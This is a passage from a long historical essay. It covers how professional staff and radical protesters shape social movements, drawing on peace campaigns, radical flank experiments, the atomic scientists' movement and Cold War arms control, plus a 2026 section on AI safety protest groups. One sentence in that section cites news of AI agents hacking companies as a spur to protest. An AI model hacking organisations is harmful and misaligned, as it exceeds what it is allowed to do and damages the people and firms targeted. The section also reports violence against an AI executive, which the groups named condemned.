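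MIRI pays its researchers and still predicts extinction in public, so salaries alone don't silence a movement. Dependence on the institutions it criticizes is a likelier cause, and if so, the remedy would be independent funding, not a return to volunteers. To test whether professional careers changed a movement's demands, a historian would need to find when the demands changed and compare the movement's professionals with activists who never took professional jobs. If those activists dropped the same demands at the same time, professional careers were probably not the reason.

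## The case for keeping outsiders alongside professionals

Unlike the arguments for and against professionalizing, which treat a movement as changing as a whole, a third view holds that a movement needs both professionals and protesters because they do different jobs. Salaried staff can draft bills, keep accounts and take journalists' calls during working hours. Protesters have no post or grant to lose, so they can keep making demands that officials find unreasonable. Officials may then prefer to settle with the professionals. Outsiders can also notice and object if the professionals' aims drift.

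The two groups can also hinder each other. Paid staff may discourage volunteers, and confrontational activists may damage the reputation of everyone who shares their cause. Researchers have studied the first effect mostly through case studies and the second mostly through experiments.

### Paid staff and volunteers

In the 1970s Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people win concessions by disrupting the institutions they deal with, and that building a formal organization uses up the energy they need for disruption. Suzanne Staggenborg disagreed in 1988, after comparing formal and informal groups in the American pro-choice movement. Holland (2004), in *Movement Professionalization*, quotes her conclusion that formal organizations "do not necessarily defuse protest". The formal groups got foundation grants more easily, and their paid staff were available every day to raise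 money and talk to the press. Staggenborg also thought that professional managers seldom start movements and instead make careers in existing organizations, though they usually care about the cause.

The pro-choice movement developed a rough division of labor. According to *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, national groups such as NARAL became more professional after the Supreme Court legalized abortion in *Roe*, and this helped them survive, lobby and go to court. Local activists protected clinics and escorted patients. However, *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) links professionalization to fewer new tactics, and links innovation to people like the antiabortion side's lone activists. But the antiabortion side was trying to overturn a legal right that the pro-choice side was defending, so staffing may not explain the difference in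 innovation.

In *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (1994), Kleidman compared three American peace campaigns using their records, interviews and, for the most recent, his own experience as an activist in it. The campaigns' main organizations differed greatly in how much they relied on staff. The budgets below are yearly maximums in 1984 dollars.

| Organization | Paid staff at peak | Budget | Local chapters |
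|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Peace Campaign, 1936–37 | 200 | almost $2 million | almost 1,700, mostly of one or two people |
| SANE, against nuclear tests, 1957–63 | 12 | $760,000 | 175 |
| Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, 1979–86 | 25 national, 55 local | $1.3 million | 1,800 |

The Emergency Peace Campaign wanted the United States to stay neutral as another world war approached. Wealthy Quaker families paid for it, and its staff planned public meetings that local contacts helped run. Many of the staff worked for subsistence wages, so they were close to being volunteers. Every chapter closed when the national office did.

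SANE's founders had planned on lobbying and publicity, and did not expect volunteers to form so many chapters. Its leaders later lost many of these volunteers by responding timidly when members of Congress accused the group of communist ties. The test ban campaign also had a confrontational wing, the Committee for Nonviolent Action, which had only one paid staff member. Its handful of pacifists sailed into Pacific test zones and blockaded missile sites.

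The freeze campaign aimed to halt the nuclear arms race, and one of its most successful tactics came from a paid organizer, Randy Kehler. In 1980 he ran a local referendum on the freeze in western Massachusetts, which passed in 59 of 62 towns even as the region backed Ronald Reagan for president. Volunteers elsewhere copied it, and staff trained them and encouraged them to adapt the campaign to their own towns. After leading Democrats took up the proposal, the national office gave more attention to Congress and less to the chapters. Its large donors withdrew after Reagan's re-election in 1984, but many chapters outlasted the national office's decline.

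In each of the three campaigns, staff brought in some volunteers, took over some of the volunteers' work and discouraged other volunteers. Whether the staff spent their money on lobbyists or on training mattered a great deal. Kleidman did not find that the antinuclear campaigns shrank because officials had tightened their control, which is what Michels's theory would predict. But the campaigns also took place in different political climates. SANE began while the influence of McCarthyism lingered, while the freeze could draw on people who had learned to organize in the 1960s. Comparing three cases can show that paid staff and a large volunteer base are compatible, but it can't isolate how much the staff contributed.

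Holland studied one group, Solutions to Issues of Concern to Knoxvillians, which campaigned on health care and welfare for poor people in Knoxville, Tennessee. She interviewed 42 members, read the group's papers and took part in its work from 1996 to 1999. The group had no paid staff for almost a year around 1990. Volunteers kept it running but could not take on new campaigns, and its budget, once more than $50,000, fell below $9,000. A new director then won enough grants to bring the budget back above $43,000. A later director cut an out-of-date mailing list from 800 names to 80 and sent members through low-income neighborhoods to recruit. By 1997 the group had 200 members, most of them directly affected by the issues it worked on. Long-time members chose the staff and monitored their conduct.

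Holland concludes that professional staff were good for the group, but she sat on its board. Both directors also had a popular new issue to work with, first prenatal care and then welfare reform, so she can't separate their effect from that of the issues. The group had also won its first campaign, over hospital care for the poor, before it hired anyone. Its founder did this organizing as an employee of the local legal aid office, so the group relied on paid work even in its volunteer years.

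### How radicals affect moderates

The radical flank effect occurs when a confrontational group changes how the public or officials see a more moderate group working for the same cause, as Earth First! did in American environmentalism. The effect is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the confrontational group's bad reputation spreads to them. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest, describes a likely negative case. Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, disrupted a rush-hour train station in a mainly working-class area, which probably made climate activists in general look privileged.

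The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984. He found that white donors gave more to moderate Black civil rights organizations as more radical ones appeared. But a moderate organization can gain from radicals while the radicals' demands are set back. Kleidman cites Jenkins and Eckert, who argued that rich donors' preference for moderate, professional groups softened the civil rights movement as a whole and left its grassroots activists with less to do.

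Historical cases also leave the direction of causation unclear, because activists may turn to radical tactics when moderates are already winning support. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on 2,772 people that avoided this problem. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers varied whether the first group's aims were moderate or radical, and whether its tactics were, but kept the description of the second group the same.

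In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood and entrails. In the climate experiment, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Participants liked the radical group much less when it used these tactics, but they liked the moderate group slightly more. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2. The gain in both experiments was about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between respondents. Radical aims without radical tactics did not raise support for the moderates.

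Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors a positive result, because people who read about two groups within minutes of each other will compare them. They also expect the benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one.

Other experiments have had less encouraging results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment on 8,001 French people. Some read about a peaceful march, and others about activists who occupied an office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and it did not increase support for a moderate climate group. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found a benefit for moderates in a British experiment on university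 catering, but in an American experiment on fracking, the radicals became less popular and the moderates did not benefit.

Researchers agree more about the damage radicals do to themselves. Feinberg and Willer had earlier worked on six experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business. The harm may not extend to the wider cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protests hurt the activists' image but not support for climate action. The French result contradicts this, so campaigners can't assume that radical protest will help moderates or that it will leave support for the cause intact.

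All these experiments randomly assigned what participants read, so they can show that a description of a protest caused a difference in sympathy, but not whether the sympathy would last a week or whether a legislator would vote differently.

A survey by Ozden and Ostarek (2023), *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*, came closer to real conditions. Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted to end new oil and gas projects, planned to block the M25 motorway around London for a week. Because the researchers knew the dates in advance, the pollster YouGov could question 1,741 people just before the action and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth, but they did not become more supportive of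 climate policies.

This design follows the same people through a real campaign, but everyone in Britain could have seen the news, so there was no comparison group. A United Nations climate summit took place at the same time. Someone who followed climate news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both organizations, which could produce the same pattern without any flank effect.

Evidence about policy is scarcer. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies, and that it made politicians take public positions on new drilling licences. The group's effect on support for the climate movement was less clear. It gave up disruptive protest in 2025, saying it had won its demand for a ban on new licences. By then its members had taken considerable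 personal risks, at a time when states and companies were cracking down harder on climate protest (Berglund, *The Growing Criminalization of Climate and Environmental Protests*, 2025).

### Protest and public campaigns over AI

AI safety had almost no outsiders of this kind until recently. Two people came to the first British protest held by PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. It took place in 2023 outside Google DeepMind's London office. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". ControlAI combines the insider and outsider roles, since its paid staff both brief legislators and ask the public to write to them.

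Support for AI protest campaigns grew quickly in 2026, but turnout is still uneven. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days in September. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at a November PauseAI rally at about 1,000. Only about two dozen people joined a September protest at a technology conference in San Francisco, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

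An insider helped bring about the September surge, as did news of AI agents hacking companies. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) connects that month's protest outside Downing Street to an Anthropic researcher's warning that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. Radical flank researchers study how protesters affect professionals, but in this case a professional's credentials and frankness helped the protesters a great deal.

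PauseAI does not let its members break the law. If the experiments by Simpson and colleagues are a guide, its radical demand alone will not make the field's policy experts look more moderate, because only radical tactics had that effect. PauseAI would have to help those experts by reaching voters and drawing attention instead. Other activists have gone further. Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside DeepMind's office because he had attended a brief PauseAI protest and thought it was too easy to ignore.

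Many people in the field worry most about violence. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, Transformer reports, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, and anyone can post on the server, but an opponent could use this connection to present the whole movement as one dangerous group. The shared funders that Leicht points to make that easier.

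Moderate organizations can try to keep their distance from radicals. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after about two weeks. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Simpson and colleagues would expect such a public break to help the moderates. PauseAI evidently still grew a few months after the attack on Altman's home, though the alarming news of September could have hidden considerable damage, especially among officials.

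A larger protest movement may also have aims other than preventing extinction. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners for an American protest in October 2026. In London, Extinction Rebellion marched in December with Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* campaign, whose complaints include misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environmental damage from data centers. These groups can put pressure on AI companies, but they are poorly placed to notice if safety professionals stop working on extinction risk, since that was never their main concern. PauseAI could notice, because it still makes the original demand.

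Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which combined work inside Parliament with popular support outside it. That campaign took twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, to end Britain's part in the trade, and about three decades more to abolish slavery itself, which is longer than many people in AI safety think they have.

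## Did advising the government change what the atomic scientists asked for?

A few senior physicists advised the American government on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Many junior physicists without that access began a public campaign when the war ended. Both groups feared a nuclear arms race. In 1945 the junior scientists wanted an international authority to control atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. By 1949 the leading advisers were asking the United States to hold back from developing one new weapon, the hydrogen bomb, and the president turned them down.

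### From the Franck Report to the Federation

The scientists who built the atomic bomb worked for the Manhattan Project, a secret program under General Leslie Groves. In June 1945 a group at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the secretary of war what became known as the Franck Report. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the report's co-authors included Leo Szilard, who invented the nuclear chain reaction, and Eugene Rabinowitch, later the Bulletin's founding editor. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union, and they proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries instead. According to *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, an undergraduate thesis on the movement (Drueding, 2004), they wanted a demonstration only if international control looked likely. Otherwise the government might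 keep the bomb hidden, leaving other countries to guess whether such a weapon worked.

The report had little effect. The government's existing scientific panel, made up of J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, recommended using the bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* recounts that Szilard and 68 colleagues petitioned President Truman against its use in July. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

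Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites then formed local groups, which united in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The Federation soon changed "Atomic" to "American" to let in other scientists. None of the four panel members joined the movement, and most of the delegates in Washington were under 35. Time's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world* describes a nearly penniless lobby in a fifth-floor attic, nine-tenths of whose members had never voted. Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists* puts the wider movement at about 3,000 scientists, and the Federation's own timeline, *Our History*, lists nearly 2,500 members by 1948.

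The atomic scientists told the public that the bomb could not be kept secret for long, that there was no defense against it, and that the world therefore had to control it together. Four scientists at Oak Ridge went further and wrote to 154 prominent people, mostly American and British, about setting up a world government, according to Inkstick, an online magazine on security policy. More than 100 replied.

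### Civilian control

The Federation's first fight was over who would control atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945 the War Department proposed the May-Johnson bill, which gave a part-time commission broad power over nuclear research and allowed military officers to hold the two full-time posts. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could face ten years in prison. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill in a telegram, and Oppenheimer told the Los Alamos scientists that opposing it publicly would do harm. Many of them believed him because he had let them discuss their work freely during the war. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under much tighter secrecy and were quicker to object. Their protests helped reopen the congressional hearings, and by December the bill had failed.

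Senator Brian McMahon's rival bill proposed a full-time civilian commission, gave peaceful uses of atomic energy as much attention as weapons, and allowed for a later treaty. It was doing well until February 1946, when news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information to the Soviet Union. Letters supporting the bill almost stopped. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with access to everything the commission did. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, won General Eisenhower's support and negotiated a weaker version of Vandenberg's proposal, although some colleagues thought he could have gotten more.

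Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. The scientists had won civilian control, but Congress had renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". The original bill treated atomic information as open unless the commission restricted it, and the Act reversed this. The Act also gave the FBI wide powers and allowed the death penalty for deliberate leaks. Federation leaders had still pushed for the amended bill as a compromise.

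Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, credits the victory to how well the Federation organized public support. Truman had also endorsed a civilian commission early in 1946, so the scientists were not opposing the whole government. Still, young scientists with no official standing had defeated a War Department bill that their most famous colleagues supported.

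### International control and the Baruch Plan

Most members cared more about international control, and for that they relied on an insider, Oppenheimer. He was the main author of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a March 1946 State Department plan for an international authority that would run everything from uranium mines to power plants. The authority would also do research, partly because good scientists would not want to work only as inspectors. The Federation's groups were delighted and promoted the report across the country.

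Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. William Higinbotham, the Federation's chairman, wrote in his journal that the news made him feel "quite sick", but no movement group criticized the choice publicly. The groups asked the public to support the plan and left the political maneuvering to Oppenheimer, who couldn't stop Baruch from changing it.

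The Baruch Plan required countries to give up their Security Council veto over the enforcement of nuclear rules. The Soviet Union refused. It proposed instead that countries promise not to make or use nuclear weapons and that they destroy existing ones within three months, but it left the details vague. In September 1946 a scientific committee with Soviet and American members agreed that control was technically possible, but carefully avoided saying whether it was politically possible. By March 1947 the movement's groups had nearly given up. The United Nations talks formally ended in deadlock in 1948.

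Baruch's changes may not have mattered. The Soviet government had reason to reject any plan that left the United States as the only country with the bomb while the plan took effect. The Federation's essay *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* says Soviet leaders wanted nuclear weapons of their own before accepting a plan. More public protest from the scientists would not have removed this problem.

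### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

The 1946 Act also created the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired the committee. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Lawrence and the physicist Edward Teller pressed for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

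In October all eight committee members present advised against a crash program. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the weapon, because using it would kill enormous numbers of civilians. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it too, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke its promise. Members hoped American restraint would show a sincere wish to end the arms race. The Franck Report had expressed a similar hope four years earlier.

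But the committee also recommended producing more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. Franck's group had wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race altogether. The advisers accepted that the United States would keep a nuclear arsenal and argued about how destructive its weapons should be. Within those limits, they gave bold advice that powerful officials did not want to hear. Because the advice was secret, they could not ask the public to write to Congress, as the Federation had in 1945.

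Truman rejected the advice on January 31, 1950, and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. At a hearing the following spring, a board questioned him about his Communist friends and relatives and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The government had known about many of these friends when it put him in charge of Los Alamos. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June 1954 the commissioners agreed, four to one.

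The commissioners based their decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not on his hydrogen-bomb advice. But other advisers had seen the government examine his policy advice for evidence that he was a security risk. Oppenheimer never belonged to the Federation, but Briggle thinks the case further weakened scientists' political influence by damaging their reputation for trustworthiness and independence. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision, citing a flawed process.

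### Clearance and dissent

Less famous scientists had faced this problem since about 1947. Many scientific jobs were with the government, and most of those required a security clearance, which officials could delay or withdraw without proving any wrongdoing. Drueding gives the example of J. W. Mauchly. He lost his clearance in January 1950 after someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which by then had been law for more than three years.

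The physicist Edward Condon, who headed the National Bureau of Standards and had helped the campaign for the McMahon bill, had more powerful friends. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, relying mostly on guilt by association, called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Scientific societies defended him and he got his clearance that July, but he was still under suspicion after he moved to industry, and he eventually moved to a university.

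The FBI also kept files on the Federation, which Wang obtained through freedom of information requests and later gave to the organization. Its article *The Early FAS and the FBI* describes informants' reports on meetings and a Navy scientist whose superiors sent him, reluctantly, to join a local chapter. Willard Libby, an atomic energy commissioner, was a distinguished chemist who had worked on the bomb himself. When he noticed that the Federation's newsletter opposed the government on several points, he asked whether the attorney general had considered adding the group to the official list of subversive organizations. The FBI planned to reply that its investigation had not found the Federation to be under Communist control. The files can't show how many members stayed quiet for fear of such questions.

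The Federation's leaders also acted on this fear. In July 1946 two men, probably Higinbotham and a colleague, told the attorney general that they feared Communists would take over their organization. Two days later, Daniel Melcher lost his job as head of the National Committee on Atomic Information, the movement's educational arm. The committee's leaders said they wanted someone better known, and 13 of its 14 staff resigned.

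The Federation kept criticizing the government. It surveyed scientists about unfair clearance decisions, and officials eventually accepted many of its recommendations. But it now spent much of its effort on protecting scientists, and less on what governments should do with the bomb.

### Why the aims narrowed

Advisory posts, political repression and the Cold War could each explain why the scientists came to ask for less. If the posts were responsible, people should have asked for less after taking them. But the best-known advisers had been cautious before the movement existed. In 1945 Oppenheimer was already telling younger colleagues to trust the government. Officials had chosen advisers who accepted official procedures, so selection explains more than co-optation does.

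The advisers may still have influenced people outside their circle. In May 1947 Oppenheimer wrote to Higinbotham that the scientists should stop behaving like "prophets of doom" and act as competent specialists, and he offered to help if they did. Alice Kimball Smith, the movement's main historian, concluded that scientists had become government advisers so quickly that they could largely "call the tune" there, which gave them less reason to campaign. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb suggests they had less influence than that, but scientists who believed they had it would have had an honest reason to leave the Federation.

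Repression better explains why scientists became quieter. Melcher lost his job in 1946 and clearance problems spread from 1947, well before the hydrogen-bomb advice. In May 1948 four members of an affiliated educational group proposed that its public statements separate scientific facts from disputed policies and personal opinions. Drueding sees this as self-censorship, because the movement had earlier refused to separate science from politics. The four may also have been trying to be accurate, and their memo is weak evidence about thousands of scientists. According to Physics World, Wang argues that scientists retreated from public campaigning into private negotiation, which seemed to soften the purges at first but eventually led them to lose their influence on security policy.

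The Cold War best explains why the scientists gave up on international control, which needed Soviet agreement. Many who had never advised the government lost hope in 1947, as did those who had. The Soviet bomb came too late to cause this, though it made the hydrogen bomb much harder to oppose. The movement had also divided over what to ask for next. Some members wanted to keep supporting the United Nations and others wanted full world government, while the chemist Harold Urey considered an alliance of countries against totalitarianism. In June 1948 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, the fundraising group chaired by Albert Einstein, stopped its campaign because its members could no longer agree on a message, which ended the funding for most of the movement's educational work.

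These causes reinforced each other, since fear of Soviet spies gave officials their reason for investigating scientists. Some people kept the original aim throughout. The Federation's essay on nuclear policy places Linus Pauling and Philip Morrison in a "control" school that continued to seek international limits on nuclear weapons. Other scientists accepted a limited arsenal to contain the Soviet Union, while Teller and Lawrence thought an arms race was unavoidable until the political conflict behind it ended. Because advisers disagreed this much, a president could usually find a distinguished scientist who supported what he already wanted to do.

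### Whether the scientists had much influence to lose

*The Scientists, the Statesmen and the Bomb*, a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, argues that scientists had very little influence over nuclear decisions even at the height of their fame. They conclude that to affect decisions reliably you "must yourself be the decision-maker", because prestige, expertise, good arguments and access are not enough. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, summarizes the report for readers concerned about AI risk.

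One case is Niels Bohr, perhaps the most respected physicist in the world after Einstein. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project before an arms race began. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but the next month he and Churchill secretly decided to keep the project hidden and put Bohr under surveillance.

Szilard did no better. *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), a Palladium magazine article on the same history, describes how he persuaded old associates of Truman's to get him a White House appointment, but the president sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard proposed that a group of scientists advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes disliked both the idea and the man. The article contrasts Szilard with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research. Bush won over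 the military, Congress and Roosevelt's closest aide before he asked for a new research agency, and the president approved it in under ten minutes. Bush had influence over how the United States developed the bomb, but he left decisions about its use mostly to politicians and generals and did not ask for the say in them that Szilard wanted.

Langosco accepted a weaker version of the argument, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work with. A reader called Ramiro replied that Szilard and Bohr were hardly naive or powerless, and had probably failed because the task was so hard. Officials saw them as experts on making the bomb and had no particular reason to defer to them on its use. Luck also mattered, as Roosevelt died while Szilard was trying to get a memorandum to him. Ramiro also pointed to successes such as the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects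 the ozone layer, where experts' conclusions were closer to what governments already wanted. Langosco agreed, and quoted a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute which found that better policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945–46.

Ramiro's reply seems right about international control. The Atomic Energy Act is also a problem for Burja and Lerangis's conclusion, since the scientists who changed that law were not decision-makers and mostly did not know any. Palladium's article accepts that Szilard's campaign for civilian control partly worked. The failures in the report are mostly private appeals by famous men, while the success came from a public campaign on a question that Congress had not yet settled. The hydrogen-bomb advice supports the report more strongly, because the advisers were unanimous, had an official role and still lost. But influence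 can take longer than one decision. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits a later network of American experts with a key part in creating nuclear arms control, and Szilard's ideas had helped to shape it.

### The Federation after the movement

Szilard later helped start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries met, and founded a lobbying group, the Council for a Livable World. The Federation shrank from about 30 chapters in the 1950s to two in 1970. By then it had 1,000 members, a yearly budget of $7,000 and a mostly volunteer staff, and was "very near death", according to *Revitalizing and Leading FAS* by Jeremy Stone, who took it over that year.

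Stone closed the chapter system and was the Federation's only employee for five years. He recalls in its *Public Interest Report* (2016) that critics called the organization "Jeremy and a telephone" because he worked from one room and collected famous scientists' signatures for his petitions and testimony. But membership grew by 450% between 1970 and 1974, and by the 1990s the Federation had about a dozen staff. From the mid-1980s it relied more on journalists and policy analysts than on well-known scientists.

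By 2004 the Federation had nearly become what McCarthy and Zald called a professional movement organization. Briggle gives its budget as $3 million, about two-thirds of it from foundations and one-third from government grants. Members' dues brought in $125,000, or about 4%. The Federation was also running a project against excessive official secrecy, one of its founders' main complaints, even though its government funding gave it a reason to be careful. Another project tracks the world's nuclear arsenals, which gives outsiders some of the facts they need to criticize nuclear policy.

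Professional staff can't have caused the retreat from international control, because the volunteers had lost hope of it more than twenty years before Stone arrived. But the staff did broaden the organization's purpose. In a 2026 announcement of new board members, the Federation describes itself as working on many areas of science and technology policy and trying to give experts "a seat at the policymaking table". Its founders in 1945 wanted to influence policy mainly to stop an arms race.

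## Did arms-control experts achieve more by aiming for less?

In 1945 the atomic scientists wanted an international authority to take control of nuclear weapons from national governments. Fifteen years later both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and a new group of American experts was asking for much less. They assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep their weapons, and they looked for ways to ensure that neither would gain by using them first, an approach they called arms control. The earlier movement's main proposal had ended in deadlock at the United Nations, but in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that matched the arms-control experts' ideas.

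### Why defending a city can be dangerous

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies that make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, or reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. This definition does not require fewer weapons. An agreement to replace exposed bombers with a larger number of missiles hidden in submarines would count as arms control if it made a surprise attack less tempting.

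The experts' central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first, even in a crisis or after a false alarm. The historian Benjamin Wilson explains in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), that under this theory each side should put its missiles in hardened silos and submarines. Both would then know they could retaliate after an attack, so neither would have to rush to launch.

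Missile defense can upset this balance. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The 100 survivors could still ruin the attacker's cities, so neither country attacks. Now suppose each builds a defense that can stop 100 missiles. The defense does little for a country that waits, because 900 of the attacker's 1,000 missiles get through. But a country that strikes first faces only the 100 survivors and can stop them all. Each government now does better by striking first and knows that the other does too. The defenses also encourage an arms race, because in calmer times either country can restore its power to retaliate by building more missiles.

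Many American generals found this reasoning odd. *The emergence of cooperation*, the 1992 study by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, quotes a historian as saying the reasoning seemed to imply that perhaps the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles and should leave its own cities undefended even if it could protect them.

### How the idea reached Moscow

Adler treats the arms controllers as an epistemic community. In his account, American experts worked out the theory, their government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and it spread to Soviet experts and officials before the two countries wrote it into the 1972 treaty.

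Some of the Americans were economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as an Air Force project. Albert Wohlstetter's studies there in the 1950s made the vulnerability of American bombers and missiles a near obsession among strategists. Others were scientists and engineers who advised the White House. One of them, Jerome Wiesner of MIT, directed the staff of a government study of nuclear defense and came away convinced that no defense could really protect the population in a nuclear war. In the fall of 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted a special issue to arms control. The book version sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, unheard of for such a specialized work.

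The arms-control experts did not agree on much. Adler found that they were a set of factions with common ground against their rivals, who included strategists who thought a nuclear war could be won and campaigners who wanted to abolish the weapons. Some scientists who favored disarmament accepted arms control as a temporary measure. *Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson 2014) similarly traces the field to local groups in which disarmament advocates mixed with theorists of deterrence. The experts also meant different things by "stability". According to Wilson's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, the deterrence strategists meant a fixed balance of threats, while Wiesner imagined a comprehensive control system that would keep correcting the arms race. The vague word helped people with different aims work together, but it also let the more modest aim take over without anyone having to win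 an argument against the other.

The Kennedy administration gave the experts government posts and a new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Soviet Union took longer to persuade. Its military planners seemed to have no interest in the theory in the early 1960s, though this began to change after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Scientists from the two countries kept meeting, including at a 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, where two Americans presented a paper on how missile defense could feed an arms race. A joint study group met for ten years from 1965.

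The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defenses, and a companion agreement froze each side's number of long-range missile launchers. According to Adler's notes, Soviet leaders also signed because they feared American technology and wanted recognition as equals, better relations with the West, and money for the civilian economy.

Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaties of this period partly to keep control of a world that was becoming harder to manage, and that the search for stability can't by itself explain them. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb, and after China's first nuclear test in 1964 both superpowers feared that many more countries would follow. The 1963 ban on testing in the atmosphere and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) served those interests. Meanwhile, the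 United States kept improving its arsenal to reassure its allies and skeptics at home. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the test ban might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since 1972. Negotiators argued over the number of weapons and neglected their accuracy and speed, which could make a first strike more feasible. Governments that had fully accepted his theory would have worried about those features too. Still, a general wish to reduce tension doesn't explain why two governments agreed to leave their own cities open to attack. The experts probably had the most influence on what to ban, once both governments had their own reasons to ban something.

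### Pugwash and its patron

The Udaipur meeting was one of the Pugwash conferences, whose organizers had by then publicly distanced themselves from Cyrus Eaton, the steel and railroad magnate who first paid for them. Eaton hosted the scientists' first meeting in July 1957 at his house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. He was already holding conferences there for educators, writers and diplomats, and he thought people other than scientists should also be discussing the bomb. He also called for world disarmament, attacked American foreign policy, and in a 1958 television interview compared the FBI to the Gestapo.

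Conservative commentators portrayed the conferences as a source of Soviet propaganda, and the Ford Foundation refused to fund them, partly because it found them too political. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had worked on the Franck Report, told Eaton that the meetings could unite scientists from both sides only if they avoided public statements that seemed to favor one side. In September 1960 the American organizers wrote to major newspapers to say that scientists had planned and run the conferences, and that Eaton would attend future meetings only as a guest. The leadership also decided to write an official history, which traced the conferences' origins to scientists alone. Soviet members thought their colleagues were exaggerating the problem.

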